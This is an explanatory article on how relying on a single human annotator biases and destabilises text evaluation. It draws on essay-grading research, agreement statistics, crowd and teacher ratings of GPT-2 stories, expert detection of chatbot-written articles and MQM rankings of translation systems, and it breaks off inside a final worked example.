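# Bias and instability when human evaluation of text relies on a single annotator

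## How people rate text, and how one annotator can mislead

Human evaluation of text means asking people to judge how good, accurate or safe a piece of writing is, and treating their judgments as measurements. Examination boards have relied on it for generations. Developers of translation systems, chatbots and other software that writes use people's ratings to compare systems and to check automatic scoring methods. Researchers who work on language systems usually call the people who judge annotators, though they are also called readers, markers, judges or raters. Competent annotators often disagree about the same text, so an evaluation that uses only one cannot separate the merits of the writing from that annotator's habits.

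*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) showed how much readers can disagree. Fifty-three readers graded the same 300 papers, written by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers let them use their own standards because they wanted to find out what opinions prevail when nobody controls the grading. Out of nine possible grades, every paper received at least five different ones, and 94% of the papers received at least seven.

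With 53 readers, a few unusual graders are enough to fill out a nine-point scale, so the spread alone overstates how much the readers disagreed. The median correlation between readers, which was .31, is a better guide. A correlation of 1 means two readers' grades rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated. If two readers have only a sense of the paper's merit in common, merit accounts for roughly a third of the variation in either reader's grades. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability to random error or the idiosyncratic preferences of individual readers.

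Some of the remaining disagreement had a pattern. A factor analysis grouped readers whose grades moved together into five "schools of thought". *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014), a review essay on Diederich's career, lists the factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Profession mattered less than one might expect. The lawyers, for instance, agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with other lawyers.

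The number five should be treated with some caution. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) ran a similar analysis on 20 readers and 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groups, which they said might be accidental. Later scholars of writing disliked what the 1961 study led to. Haswell recounts the complaint that it reduced reading to a scoring grid. Haswell once shared that complaint, but now replies that Diederich wanted to give teachers a common vocabulary for settling their differences. Neither the doubt about the number five nor the complaint about the scoring grid affects the raw grades.

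### From verdicts to a result

Each item in an evaluation is one thing for an annotator to judge, such as an essay, a translated sentence or a pair of chatbot answers. The organiser chooses the criteria, for example fluency, factual accuracy or overall quality, and the form of the answer. On a rating scale, the annotator gives each text a number, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise choice, the annotator sees two texts written for the same purpose and picks the better one. An annotator's harshness doesn't affect a pairwise choice, because it applies to both texts, but the chosen text may still be bad.

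The organiser combines many verdicts into one result by averaging the numbers, calculating the share of pairs that each system won, or taking a majority vote. The majority's answer often becomes the gold label, which later users treat as the correct answer for that item. Each of these methods discards information. Ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have the same average as four 3s, and a three-to-two vote produces the same gold label as a five-to-nil vote.

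Essay examiners had to choose between one annotator and several long before computers generated text. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) uses the word "connoisseurship" for the oldest method, in which a single reader marks by an internal standard, unchecked by anyone else. Around 1934, Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten experienced teachers mark seventy-five school essays by general impression on a hundred-point scale, and found that pooled marks were more reliable than one teacher's. R. K. Robertson, an examiner in Devon, applied this idea in 1940. Four teachers independently marked each of about 2,500 essays by children seeking grammar school places, and Robertson averaged the four marks, however far apart they were.

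American examiners later preferred to train their readers with scoring guides and sample essays, and to step in when two marks for the same essay differed too much. Training raises agreement, but it can do so by teaching every reader the same bias, which averaging their marks will not reveal.

### The parts of a rating

A simple model takes a rating apart:

rating = quality of the text − severity of the annotator + taste of the annotator + momentary error

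A story that deserves a 4 out of 5 can get a 3 from an annotator who marks everything half a point low, adds 0.3 points because they like first-person narration, and takes off 0.8 points because they skimmed the last page. The half point is severity, which applies equally to every text. The 0.3 points are taste, which depends on the match between this annotator and this text and is lasting, since the same person would still like first-person stories next month. When such a difference reflects what someone values or how they read, it is a perspective. The 0.8 points are momentary error, which would come out differently on another day.

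Researchers in educational measurement use a refined form of this sum, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. The model describes the odds that a rater gives a certain score rather than the one just below it. The logarithm of those odds equals the quality of the summary, minus the severity of the rater, minus the difficulty of the criterion, minus a threshold for that step on the scale. One extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7, whatever the summary.

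That equation has no term for taste, so an annotator who is harsh only towards some texts will fit it badly. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses the same family of models on hate-speech labels, treats a bad fit as information about the items, the raters or the concept rather than a fault to adjust away. In that paper, a severe rater has a high threshold for hatefulness and therefore labels fewer comments as hateful, which in ordinary speech sounds lenient.

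Separating the error into parts is useful because the parts respond to different remedies. When comparing two text-generating systems, each extra rating reduces momentary error, whether the organiser adds items or people. *GENIE* (2021), a project on standardising human evaluation, gives the usual formula, in which the standard error of an average is the standard deviation of one sample divided by the square root of the number of samples. Four times as many ratings therefore halve the error. However, the formula assumes independent samples, and a hundred ratings by one person are not independent in every relevant respect.

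An annotator's taste can affect a comparison between two systems in two ways. A dislike of stories about dogs will hurt one system on some items and its rival on others, so the effect averages out over more items. But if one system habitually writes long, chatty answers and the annotator enjoys them, that preference favors the same system on every item. Rating a thousand items would measure the preference more precisely but not remove it. Only adding annotators can do that, since others may prefer brevity.

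When two systems are compared, differences in annotators' severity cancel out if each annotator rates both systems. If one person rates system A and another rates system B, the difference in their severity can be mistaken for a difference in quality, and only adding more annotators will reduce this error.

All the annotators in a pool, meaning the population from which the organiser recruits them, may share a bias, such as a preference for longer or more confident texts. The simple sum counts this shared bias as part of "quality". Adding more items or more annotators from the same pool will not reduce it. The organiser needs a different pool or some check that doesn't rely on opinion.

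### A worked example

Suppose system A is truly better than system B by 0.1 points. Across the pool of annotators, the strength of preference for A over B follows a bell curve centred on 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

If one annotator rates unlimited items, momentary error and tastes for particular texts average out completely and severity cancels, leaving only that person's liking for A over B. The evaluation names the wrong system whenever that liking is below zero. Across annotators, the liking follows a bell curve centred half a standard deviation above zero (0.1 divided by 0.2), so this happens 31% of the time. The wrong result also looks very convincing, because an analyst who computes the margin of error from the items alone will find almost none.

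With nine independent annotators, the standard deviation of their average liking is 0.2/√9, or about 0.067. Zero is now one and a half standard deviations below the centre, so the chance of naming the wrong system falls to about 7%. With three annotators the chance would be 19%, and it takes 22 annotators to get it below 1%.

These figures assume that the pool is right on average. If every annotator adds 0.15 points to B because its answers are longer and they favour length, the centre of the curve moves from 0.1 to −0.05. One annotator then picks the wrong system 60% of the time. Adding annotators from the same pool makes the wrong result more likely, at 77% with nine annotators and about 99% with a hundred.

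Bias is a systematic slant that does not shrink when the same annotator rates more items. Instability is how much a result changes when somebody repeats the evaluation with other annotators or on another occasion. A lone annotator's taste causes both, because it slants the one study and makes the next study, with another annotator, come out differently. A slant that the whole pool shares causes bias but no instability, since every repetition gives the same wrong answer. *STABLEVAL* (2026) offers a formal test for instability, which draws random subsets of the annotators and checks whether the ranking of systems stays the same. A method can pass this test perfectly and still rank the systems in the wrong order.

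### One annotator, or one rating per item

The 31% figure applies to the single-annotator design, in which one person rates every item, but not to every evaluation that collects one rating per item. Sending a thousand items to a thousand people, one item each, means paying for the same number of ratings and gives a far better comparison.

In the same example without the shared slant, suppose each item is a pair of texts, one from A and one from B, and everything peculiar to a single rating adds a standard deviation of 1 point to the difference between them. With 100 items, one annotator who rates them all picks the wrong system 33% of the time, while a hundred annotators who rate one item each do so 16% of the time. With 1,000 items, the error rate is 31% for one annotator, 15% for five who divide the items between them, and about 0.1% for a thousand who rate one item each. Reducing this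 kind of error takes more annotators, however few ratings each item gets.

When the work is spread among several annotators but each item gets only one rating, nobody can tell whether two people would have agreed about an item, and the verdict on any particular item is as shaky as it would be if one annotator rated everything. This hardly matters to a developer comparing two systems' average quality, but it matters a great deal to a student whose essay went to the harshest marker. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, simulates the student's situation by drawing one rater at random for each essay and comparing the resulting ranking with scores that correct for the severity of twelve raters.

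Many projects fall between the two designs, using one group of annotators for the first batch of items and another group for the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that such isolated batches add variation, so a comparison needs more ratings to reach the same certainty.

### A measured case

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) provides real ratings to compare with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Eight language models summed up the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated all eight summaries of each of 290 sentences from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings with none missing. Because every person rated every summary, the components of a rating can be separated cleanly.

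The three annotators clearly differed in severity, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. They also differed in taste. Each additional emoji raised one annotator's rating by about a third of a point and another's by less than a tenth, and had no detectable effect on the third's. The mean squares that Sadab and Sakhawat report imply that an annotator's preference for one system over another varied with a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. That is more than the 0.34 points separating the best and worst of the eight systems, so the worked example is mild by comparison.

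Of the 28 differences between pairs of systems, 19 are significant under an ordinary test, which treats the sentences as the only source of chance, but none are significant under a test that treats the annotators as a sample from a larger population. Leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two cases out of three, and one system, Claude-3-Haiku, came first with one pair of annotators and last with another. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that three annotators could not produce a reliable ranking with any number of sentences, and that with the 290 sentences they had, a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators.

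Even 27 annotators may be too few, because the calculation treats the observed differences between systems as real. The annotators disagreed about the systems by more than the systems differed, so the true differences could be smaller or zero. But few tasks depend as much on taste as matching emojis to a sentence. For human scorers in a large writing assessment, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a reliability of .81 with two raters and two writing tasks per student, slightly above the .80 that required 27 people in the emoji study. That assessment had to distinguish between students, who differ from one another far more than eight competent language models do.

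### Measuring agreement

Most evaluations report a single number for how much their annotators agree. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. But it includes agreement by chance, which is more likely when most items get the same label. In the table, two annotators label two batches of ten texts as acceptable or unacceptable. Most texts in the first batch are acceptable, and the second batch is evenly split.

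| | Mostly acceptable texts | Evenly split texts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 7 | 4 |
| Only the first says acceptable | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second says acceptable | 1 | 1 |
| Both say unacceptable | 1 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. In the first batch, each annotator calls 80% of the texts acceptable. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "acceptable" for 64% of the texts and "unacceptable" for 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With an observed agreement of 80%, that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.38. In the second batch, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same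 observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. The first batch has twenty labels, sixteen "acceptable" and four "unacceptable", and two labels drawn at random from this pool would differ 34% of the time. The annotators differed on 20% of the texts, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.34, or 0.41. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. Many studies of text use alpha because it also works with more than two annotators and with missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

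Correlation is a poor measure of agreement because it ignores differences in how harshly annotators rate. If one annotator always scores exactly two points higher than another, their ratings correlate perfectly. In the emoji study, the correlations between annotators were about .17. Sadab and Sakhawat at first interpreted this as low but positive agreement, but alpha for the same ratings was 0.014.

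The average of several annotators' ratings can be fairly reliable even when individual annotators agree poorly. If the 53 essay readers of 1961 were interchangeable, a correlation of .31 between single readers would imply a correlation of about .80 between the average grades of two panels of nine. For this reason, *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) estimates the reliability of both a single annotator's rating and the mean rating over about five annotators per dialogue. High agreement does not prove that the ratings are correct, since annotators who share a bias also agree closely.

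Agreement is often low when people judge writing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects many examples from earlier research. Experts who graded stories pass or fail on criteria such as pacing, coherence and character reached kappas between .27 and .39. Seven people rating the quality of arguments reached an alpha of .22 at best. Agreement was higher for ratings of suspense, at .52 to .57.

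An agreement coefficient does not show why annotators disagreed. They may have been careless. The task may have been vague, so that one person took "coherence" to mean a plot without holes and another took it to mean smooth paragraphs. Or they may have read attentively, understood the question the same way and held different views, as the schools of thought among the essay readers did. Measuring intra-annotator agreement, by asking the same people again some weeks later, helps to expose carelessness, because a person with a settled view will mostly repeat it. Even so, the cause of disagreement can be hard to identify. When the task was to pick the better of two excerpts, kappa was .42 among readers with a master's degree in creative writing and .08 among lay readers. The lay readers may have paid less attention, or they may have paid full attention but wanted different things from the prose,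 while the graduates may have agreed because their courses had taught them similar preferences.

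## Crowd workers and English teachers rate the same stories

Around 2020, researchers who built story-writing software usually hired several people to rate each story, which should have limited the influence of any one rater's habits. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested whether it did. It first surveyed 45 papers that used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for small online tasks, to evaluate machine-written text such as stories, puns and metaphors. The papers most commonly collected three ratings per text. Fourteen didn't report the number of raters, and 32 didn't report the qualifications workers needed.

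The researchers then ran a typical evaluation several times. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write short fiction based on prompts, along with one human story for each, and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write stories for the same prompts. No story was longer than 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt, and likability (how enjoyable it was). GPT-2 wrote poorly and its stories soon strayed from the prompt, so a useful evaluation should rate them below the human ones.

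### The same task on three days

Workers rated the human stories on three separate weekdays, with the same instructions, pay and time of day. Nobody could take part twice, so only the workers changed between runs. All of them had to be in English-speaking countries and have at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 90%. A fourth group with the same qualifications rated the GPT-2 stories. The table gives the average ratings, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets, for these runs and two later ones.

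| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
| Crowd, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Crowd, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 (0.11) | 3.82 (0.05) | 3.44 (0.10) | 3.42 (0.02) |
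| Crowd, side by side, human | 3.83 (0.13) | 3.83 (0.07) | 3.49 (0.20) | 3.48 (0.03) |
| Crowd, side by side, GPT-2 | 3.82 (0.10) | 3.39 (0.04) | 2.70 (0.06) | 2.99 (−0.04) |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 (0.19) | 4.38 (0.14) | 3.82 (0.25) | 3.69 (−0.01) |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 (0.00) | 3.73 (0.17) | 2.54 (0.54) | 2.96 (−0.07) |

The comparison between the human and GPT-2 stories came out differently on each of the three days. The human stories were rated significantly better on coherence and relevance on the first day, on relevance and likability on the second, and only on coherence on the third. On likability, they trailed GPT-2's by an insignificant 0.05 points on the first day, led by 0.31 on the second, and tied on the third. A team that could pay for only one run would have published just one of these results.

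Average likability differed by 0.36 points between the first two days, although each day produced 600 ratings per criterion. If 600 different people had each supplied one rating, the averages of two days would rarely have differed by more than about 0.12 points. Most workers rated one or two stories, but a few prolific ones rated more than half of the stories between them. Even with three ratings per story, a day's average could therefore depend on how harshly a handful of people rated.

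The design made this worse because different workers rated the human stories and the GPT-2 stories, so differences in how harshly they rated did not cancel out. In another run, workers with equally good records from countries where English is not the main language rated the human stories. Their average for coherence was 3.45, well below the 3.82 that the other pool had given GPT-2. Taken at face value, the ratings make GPT-2 significantly better than the human writers at coherence, grammar and relevance.

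Many workers also barely read the stories. The website records how long each task stays open, but workers open several at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story actually averaged 22, with a median of 13. When the researchers removed everyone with a median under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual runs. Requiring workers to have a 99% approval rate and 10,000 accepted tasks hardly helped, probably because employers on the site seldom reject work and almost everyone's approval rate is high. On the second day, the 40-second filter raised the average for coherence from 3.92 to 4.33. It left likability at 3.67, still well above the unfiltered averages of the other two days, so haste doesn't fully explain the differences between days.

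### Rating two stories side by side

Another group of workers saw the human story and the GPT-2 story for the same prompt together and rated both. The GPT-2 stories now scored clearly lower on coherence, relevance and likability. The widest gap was 0.79 points, on relevance. Grammar scores stayed level, which is reasonable because GPT-2 mostly wrote grammatical sentences.

Karpinska and colleagues attribute the improvement to calibration. Workers who see only rambling stories get used to them and rate them generously, but a human story alongside gives them a standard for comparison. The average relevance scores fit this explanation, because the human stories scored about the same as on the third day while GPT-2's fell from 3.44 to 2.70. However, side-by-side rating also means the same worker scores both stories, so differences in severity between workers cancel out when the scores are compared.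 With only one run of each kind for GPT-2, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from each effect.

Agreement did not improve. Alpha stayed between −0.04 and 0.20, so the workers still differed over which stories were good. However, their average ratings now put the two sources in the right order, an improvement that alpha did not reflect.

Later work also favours comparison. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which comparing pieces of student writing made teachers' assessments more consistent and accurate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators who compared two answers identified the better one more successfully than annotators who scored answers against a rubric, and took a median of 1.92 minutes rather than 4.73. The better answer won 66.9% of the comparisons. This result did not depend on any single annotator,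 as the figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when each was left out in turn. Individual choices were much less dependable, matching the majority of the other annotators about two times in three.

### Three teachers and a meeting

Karpinska and colleagues also recruited three English teachers through their personal networks. Each teacher rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written the second batch. The teachers rated the human stories 0.65 points higher on coherence, 1.28 on relevance and 0.73 on likability, and saw no real difference in grammar.

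The teachers and the crowd differ less than they first appear to. For the coherence of GPT-2's stories, the crowd's average was 3.82 and the teachers' was 3.73. The paper's discussion compares the teachers' scores with crowd scores of 4.11 for coherence, 3.71 for relevance and 3.37 for likability, but those are the first day's scores for the human stories. The teachers' evaluation also had a better design, because the same three people rated both the human and the GPT-2 stories. When crowd workers also rated both, in the side-by-side run, they found gaps about two-thirds as wide as the teachers did.

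The teachers did not agree with one another much more than the crowd workers did. Their alphas for the human-written stories were close to the crowd's on the first day. Their alpha for grammar was only 0.19, even though all three teachers gave the same grammar rating to 35.5% of these stories. It was low partly because most of the stories earned high marks. The teachers agreed most on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, which they also said was the easiest aspect of those stories to judge.

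Three other teachers, whom the researchers found on the freelancing website Upwork, rated the same 400 stories and again put the human ones ahead on coherence, relevance and likability. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, hired another three teachers for their own set of 200 human and 200 GPT-2 stories and got the same result. However, their teachers gave human stories an average of 3.76 for grammar, while the first panel gave 4.50. The difference in stories may account for some of that gap. The grammar criterion was also loosely defined, and one of Chiang and Lee's teachers did not count punctuation mistakes as grammar mistakes.

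Two of the original teachers later met to go over 60 ratings on which they had differed most, covering grammar, coherence and relevance. They first rated the stories again without seeing their old ratings. In about 20% of cases, one of them now disagreed with their own earlier rating, which the researchers attributed to honest lapses of judgment. The teachers then discussed the stories still in dispute and settled about 80% of them. Some disputes arose because one teacher lacked general knowledge that the story relied on. In others, one teacher marked slang down as incorrect and the other accepted it as right for the prompt. The remaining disagreements came from differences in how strictly the teachers rated.

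The teachers identified causes for their disagreement when they met, but the percentages need careful interpretation. They discussed their most extreme disagreements, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second try, whatever caused them. Two people may also converge because one gives way, and there was no outside standard to show that the agreed rating was better. The work was also slow, taking two meetings of about two hours each. Discussion is probably most worth the time before the main rating starts, when it can reveal that a criterion such as "grammar" is too loosely defined.

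A single annotator has no second rater to disagree with. Having the annotator rate some stories twice would catch many of the lapses, but not the problem with slang.

### More raters or better ones

The study directly shows that three ratings per story did not keep the results stable. None of its runs compared one rater with several, so it does not measure how much worse a single worker or teacher would have done. The ChatEval paper, which presents an evaluator made of language models, later cited the study as evidence against relying on a single perspective.

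Karpinska and colleagues advise using expert raters whenever possible. If crowd workers are necessary, they recommend showing human-written stories alongside machine-generated ones, adding practice items and a language test, and filtering by actual working time. They also suggest capping the number of stories per worker, which forces the organiser to recruit more people, but they don't suggest collecting more ratings per story.

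The benefit of adding raters depends on how reliable each rating is. If alpha stands for the reliability of a single rating, the crowd's alpha of 0.14 for coherence on the first day implies that an average rating would need about 25 workers per story to reach a reliability of 0.80. It would take as many teachers to rate the coherence of human stories, where their alpha was also 0.14, but only four to rate the relevance of GPT-2's stories, where it was 0.54. On the second day the crowd's alpha was about zero, so adding more such raters would not have helped to tell the stories apart.

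Extra workers would not have fixed the calibration either, since everyone who sees only GPT-2 stories may gradually rate them more generously. For that problem, the researchers' advice is clearly better than adding raters. But the swings between days probably depended a good deal on which workers happened to take part, and the direct remedy is to spread the ratings over more people.

Crowd workers were not much cheaper than teachers. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 from the first group of teachers and $262.50 from the teachers on Upwork. If the organiser discards 42% of the crowd workers' ratings, each remaining rating costs about 41 cents, compared with 31 and 44 cents for the two groups of teachers.

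The teachers needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale, but most crowd workers stop after one or two. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports a similar warm-up among people judging whether news was machine-written. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items. After about 30 items it declined, and they increasingly answered "fake", apparently from fatigue. An annotator who rates everything alone gets plenty of practice but may be tired for most of the evaluation.

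Choosing experts also changes whose taste the evaluation measures. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers to choose between literary excerpts by human writers and by prompted chatbots. On writing quality, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts and the general readers preferred the chatbots', with odds ratios for the chatbots' excerpts of 0.13 and 1.82 respectively, where 1 means no preference. Adding general readers to the trained panel could therefore have reversed its verdict instead of making it more stable. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) modelled the preferences of 101 readers and found a similar split. One group, mostly lay readers, favoured readability and rich wording, while the other, mostly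 experts, gave more weight to theme, rhetoric and emotional movement. Agreement among three English teachers can therefore be a poor guide to what people enjoy on Reddit.

### Five expert readers and their vote

A panel's rating of story quality can't be checked against a known correct answer, but its judgment of whether a person or a machine wrote a text can. Researchers can therefore use the authorship task to count the mistakes that adding annotators corrects.

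Some annotators add no useful information to a vote. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether texts were written by a human or by GPT-3. The workers were right 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would give, and alpha was close to zero. They cited formality, clarity and spelling mistakes both as signs of a human author and as signs of a machine. One worker took perfect punctuation as proof of a human, because a computer would make mistakes, while another took a missing comma as proof of a human, because a computer would not. Practice on three examples with the answers explained raised accuracy only to 55%.

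Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who could do much better. Five freelancers who often used chatbots for writing or editing read 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and chatbots from 2024 wrote the other half to the same headlines. The chatbot articles in the first two batches came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The third batch used paraphrased GPT-4o articles, and the fourth used articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the last batch, the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the signs of chatbot writing that the five readers had listed.

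Most studies of this kind of detection report only their participants' pooled accuracy, according to the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026). Russell and colleagues published figures for each person, and the error counts in the table are calculated from those figures.

| | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Errors in first 60 articles | Errors in all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
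| Annotator 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 2 | 15 |
| Annotator 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1 | 36 |
| Annotator 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 6 | 64 |
| Annotator 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 5 | 13 |
| Annotator 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2 | 12 |
| Majority vote of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The majority vote made one mistake, while the best individual made twelve. A vote is this accurate only if the voters misjudge different articles. If each person's errors had fallen at random within each batch, the majority would have got one or two articles wrong, which is about what happened, so these five had almost no blind spots in common. Their explanations suggest this is because they relied on different clues. Annotator 1 noticed that chatbots kept naming people Emily or Sarah, Annotator 4 looked at the flow and purpose of the article, and Annotator 5 asked whether the quotations sounded like speech.

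Annotator 3's results show the danger of relying on one person. This reader caught every article by Claude, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro and none in the last batch, which o1-Pro wrote with the added instructions. o1-Pro used contractions and casual words such as "just" and "actually", which Annotator 3 took for signs of a human writer. If Annotator 3 had been the only judge, the researchers would have concluded that o1-Pro's articles usually pass for human work, and always do with the added instructions. The other four annotators caught between 87% and 100% of the last batch.

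A trial run would not have identified the right annotator either. Annotator 2 did best on the first batch, with a single error, but then made 35 errors in the next 240 articles. Many of these were on articles written by Claude, because Annotator 2 did not know which words Claude uses often. Annotator 4 nearly failed the trial but finished second.

The researchers did use that batch as an entrance test, with a pass mark of 90%, so the paper's title is slightly too strong. Of ten further freelancers with the right background, only four passed both a short preliminary quiz and the full test. Four people who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and about half of the human ones. They were nearly as confident as the experts (an average of 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39), so a researcher who hired one of them could not have told from that person's confidence that the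 judgments were unreliable.

At an average of $2.82 per judgment, five votes cost about $14 an article. One reader as good as Annotator 5 would be enough for a rough estimate of how many articles in a large collection are machine-written. A school deciding whether to accuse a student has more reason to pay for all five votes, because the majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles. Individually, each of the five experts wrongly flagged at least two, and Annotator 2 flagged 18.

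## Professional translators rank translation systems

Some of the disagreement over stories came from haste and from loosely defined criteria such as "grammar". These problems should be smaller with professional translators who regularly rate translations and follow detailed guidelines. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether repeating an evaluation with such annotators produces the same ranking of translation systems.

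Researchers at Google collected nearly 140,000 ratings. Seven translators rated 15 German versions of 181 English documents, and six others rated 13 Chinese versions. Most of the German versions came from software, but at least one was a human translation. Three translators independently rated each version, one segment (usually a sentence) at a time.

### Marking errors

The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method that grew out of European research projects between 2012 and 2018. Annotators highlight each error, choose a category for it, such as mistranslation or grammar, and label it major or minor. A formula then converts the errors into penalty points. In the usual weighting, from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

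Suppose a system translates "The museum is closed on Mondays, but the garden stays open until dusk" as "Das Museum ist montags geschlossen aber der Garten bleibt bis zum Morgengrauen auf".

| Marked error | Problem | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Morgengrauen" | Means dawn, not dusk | Major | 5 |
| "auf" | Too colloquial for a museum notice | Minor | 1 |
| No comma before "aber" | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
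| Total | | | 6.1 |

Lower totals are better. The annotator never has to decide what a 3 out of 5 means, but the annotator's strictness still affects the total. A stricter translator might call "auf" a major error, which would raise the total to 10.1. After inspecting the ratings, Riley and colleagues suspected that their translators differed mostly in strictness and that few were doing the task incorrectly.

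Such decisions matter because good systems have similar scores. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, the averages for German range from 0.81 to 2.96 points per segment, with three systems between 1.16 and 1.18. Over the 1,315 segments of the German test, a difference of 0.01 points per segment adds up to about 13 points, which can result from just three errors that one translator calls major and another calls minor.

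Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For two German translators who had rated the same documents, tau averaged 0.69, so they disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of systems in six. The Chinese translators averaged 0.85, or about one pair in thirteen. But on single documents, the Chinese translators agreed less than the German ones, with a tau of 0.29 against 0.40. Part of this reversal may arise because averages over more documents are steadier, and two Chinese translators had 90 or 91 documents in common, while two German translators had at most 52.

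### Would a second study give the same ranking?

Riley and colleagues measure stability with what they call stable ranking probability, the chance that a second study with the same design confirms every statistically significant difference that the first one found. Suppose the first study finds system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. In the second study, A must again score better than B and C better than D, by any margin. The measure ignores pairs that the first study did not find significantly different.

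Paying translators to repeat an evaluation hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the researchers simulated the repetitions with the ratings they already had:

1. Choose a design, including the number of documents and the rule for assigning them to translators.
2. Draw that number of documents at random.
3. For each document, choose one of the three translators who rated it, and leave out the other two translators' ratings.
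4. Average each system's penalty points and test every pair of systems for a significant difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 50 simulated studies of the same documents. Then draw new documents and start again, up to a total of 250 studies.
6. Treat each study in turn as the original and every other study of the same documents as a repetition. The stable ranking probability is the share of these comparisons in which the repetition confirms the original.

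With five groups of 50 studies, step 6 makes 12,250 comparisons.

Riley and colleagues chose the all-or-nothing rule because many of the systems differ so much that almost any study can separate them, and these easy pairs dominate an average Kendall's tau, the measure that *STABLEVAL* uses. As a side effect, a study too small to find any significant difference counts as stable, because it cannot be contradicted. But Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen measures, and all of them favoured the same designs.

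The simulated repetitions probably resemble one another more than real ones would, because any two with the same documents have the same translator, and therefore identical ratings, for about a third of them. Even so, the charts for the researchers' recommended design show probabilities of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, depending on the language, the number of documents and any adjustment of the scores. At 0.85, about one repetition in seven reverses at least one significant result, even though experienced professionals rated the same documents.

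### Who rates which version

Stability depended heavily on whether one translator rated every system's version of a document. The invented example below shows why. Systems A and B have each translated ten documents, and two translators, one harsh and one lenient, rate the translations. Both find A better, but the harsh one gives twice as many penalty points.

| | System A | System B | Apparent winner |
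|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty from the lenient translator | 1.0 | 1.2 | A |
| Average penalty from the harsh translator | 2.0 | 2.4 | A |
| Versions assigned separately: the harsh translator rates 7 of A's and 3 of B's | 1.70 | 1.56 | B |
| Versions kept together: the harsh translator rates 7 of each | 1.70 | 2.04 | A |

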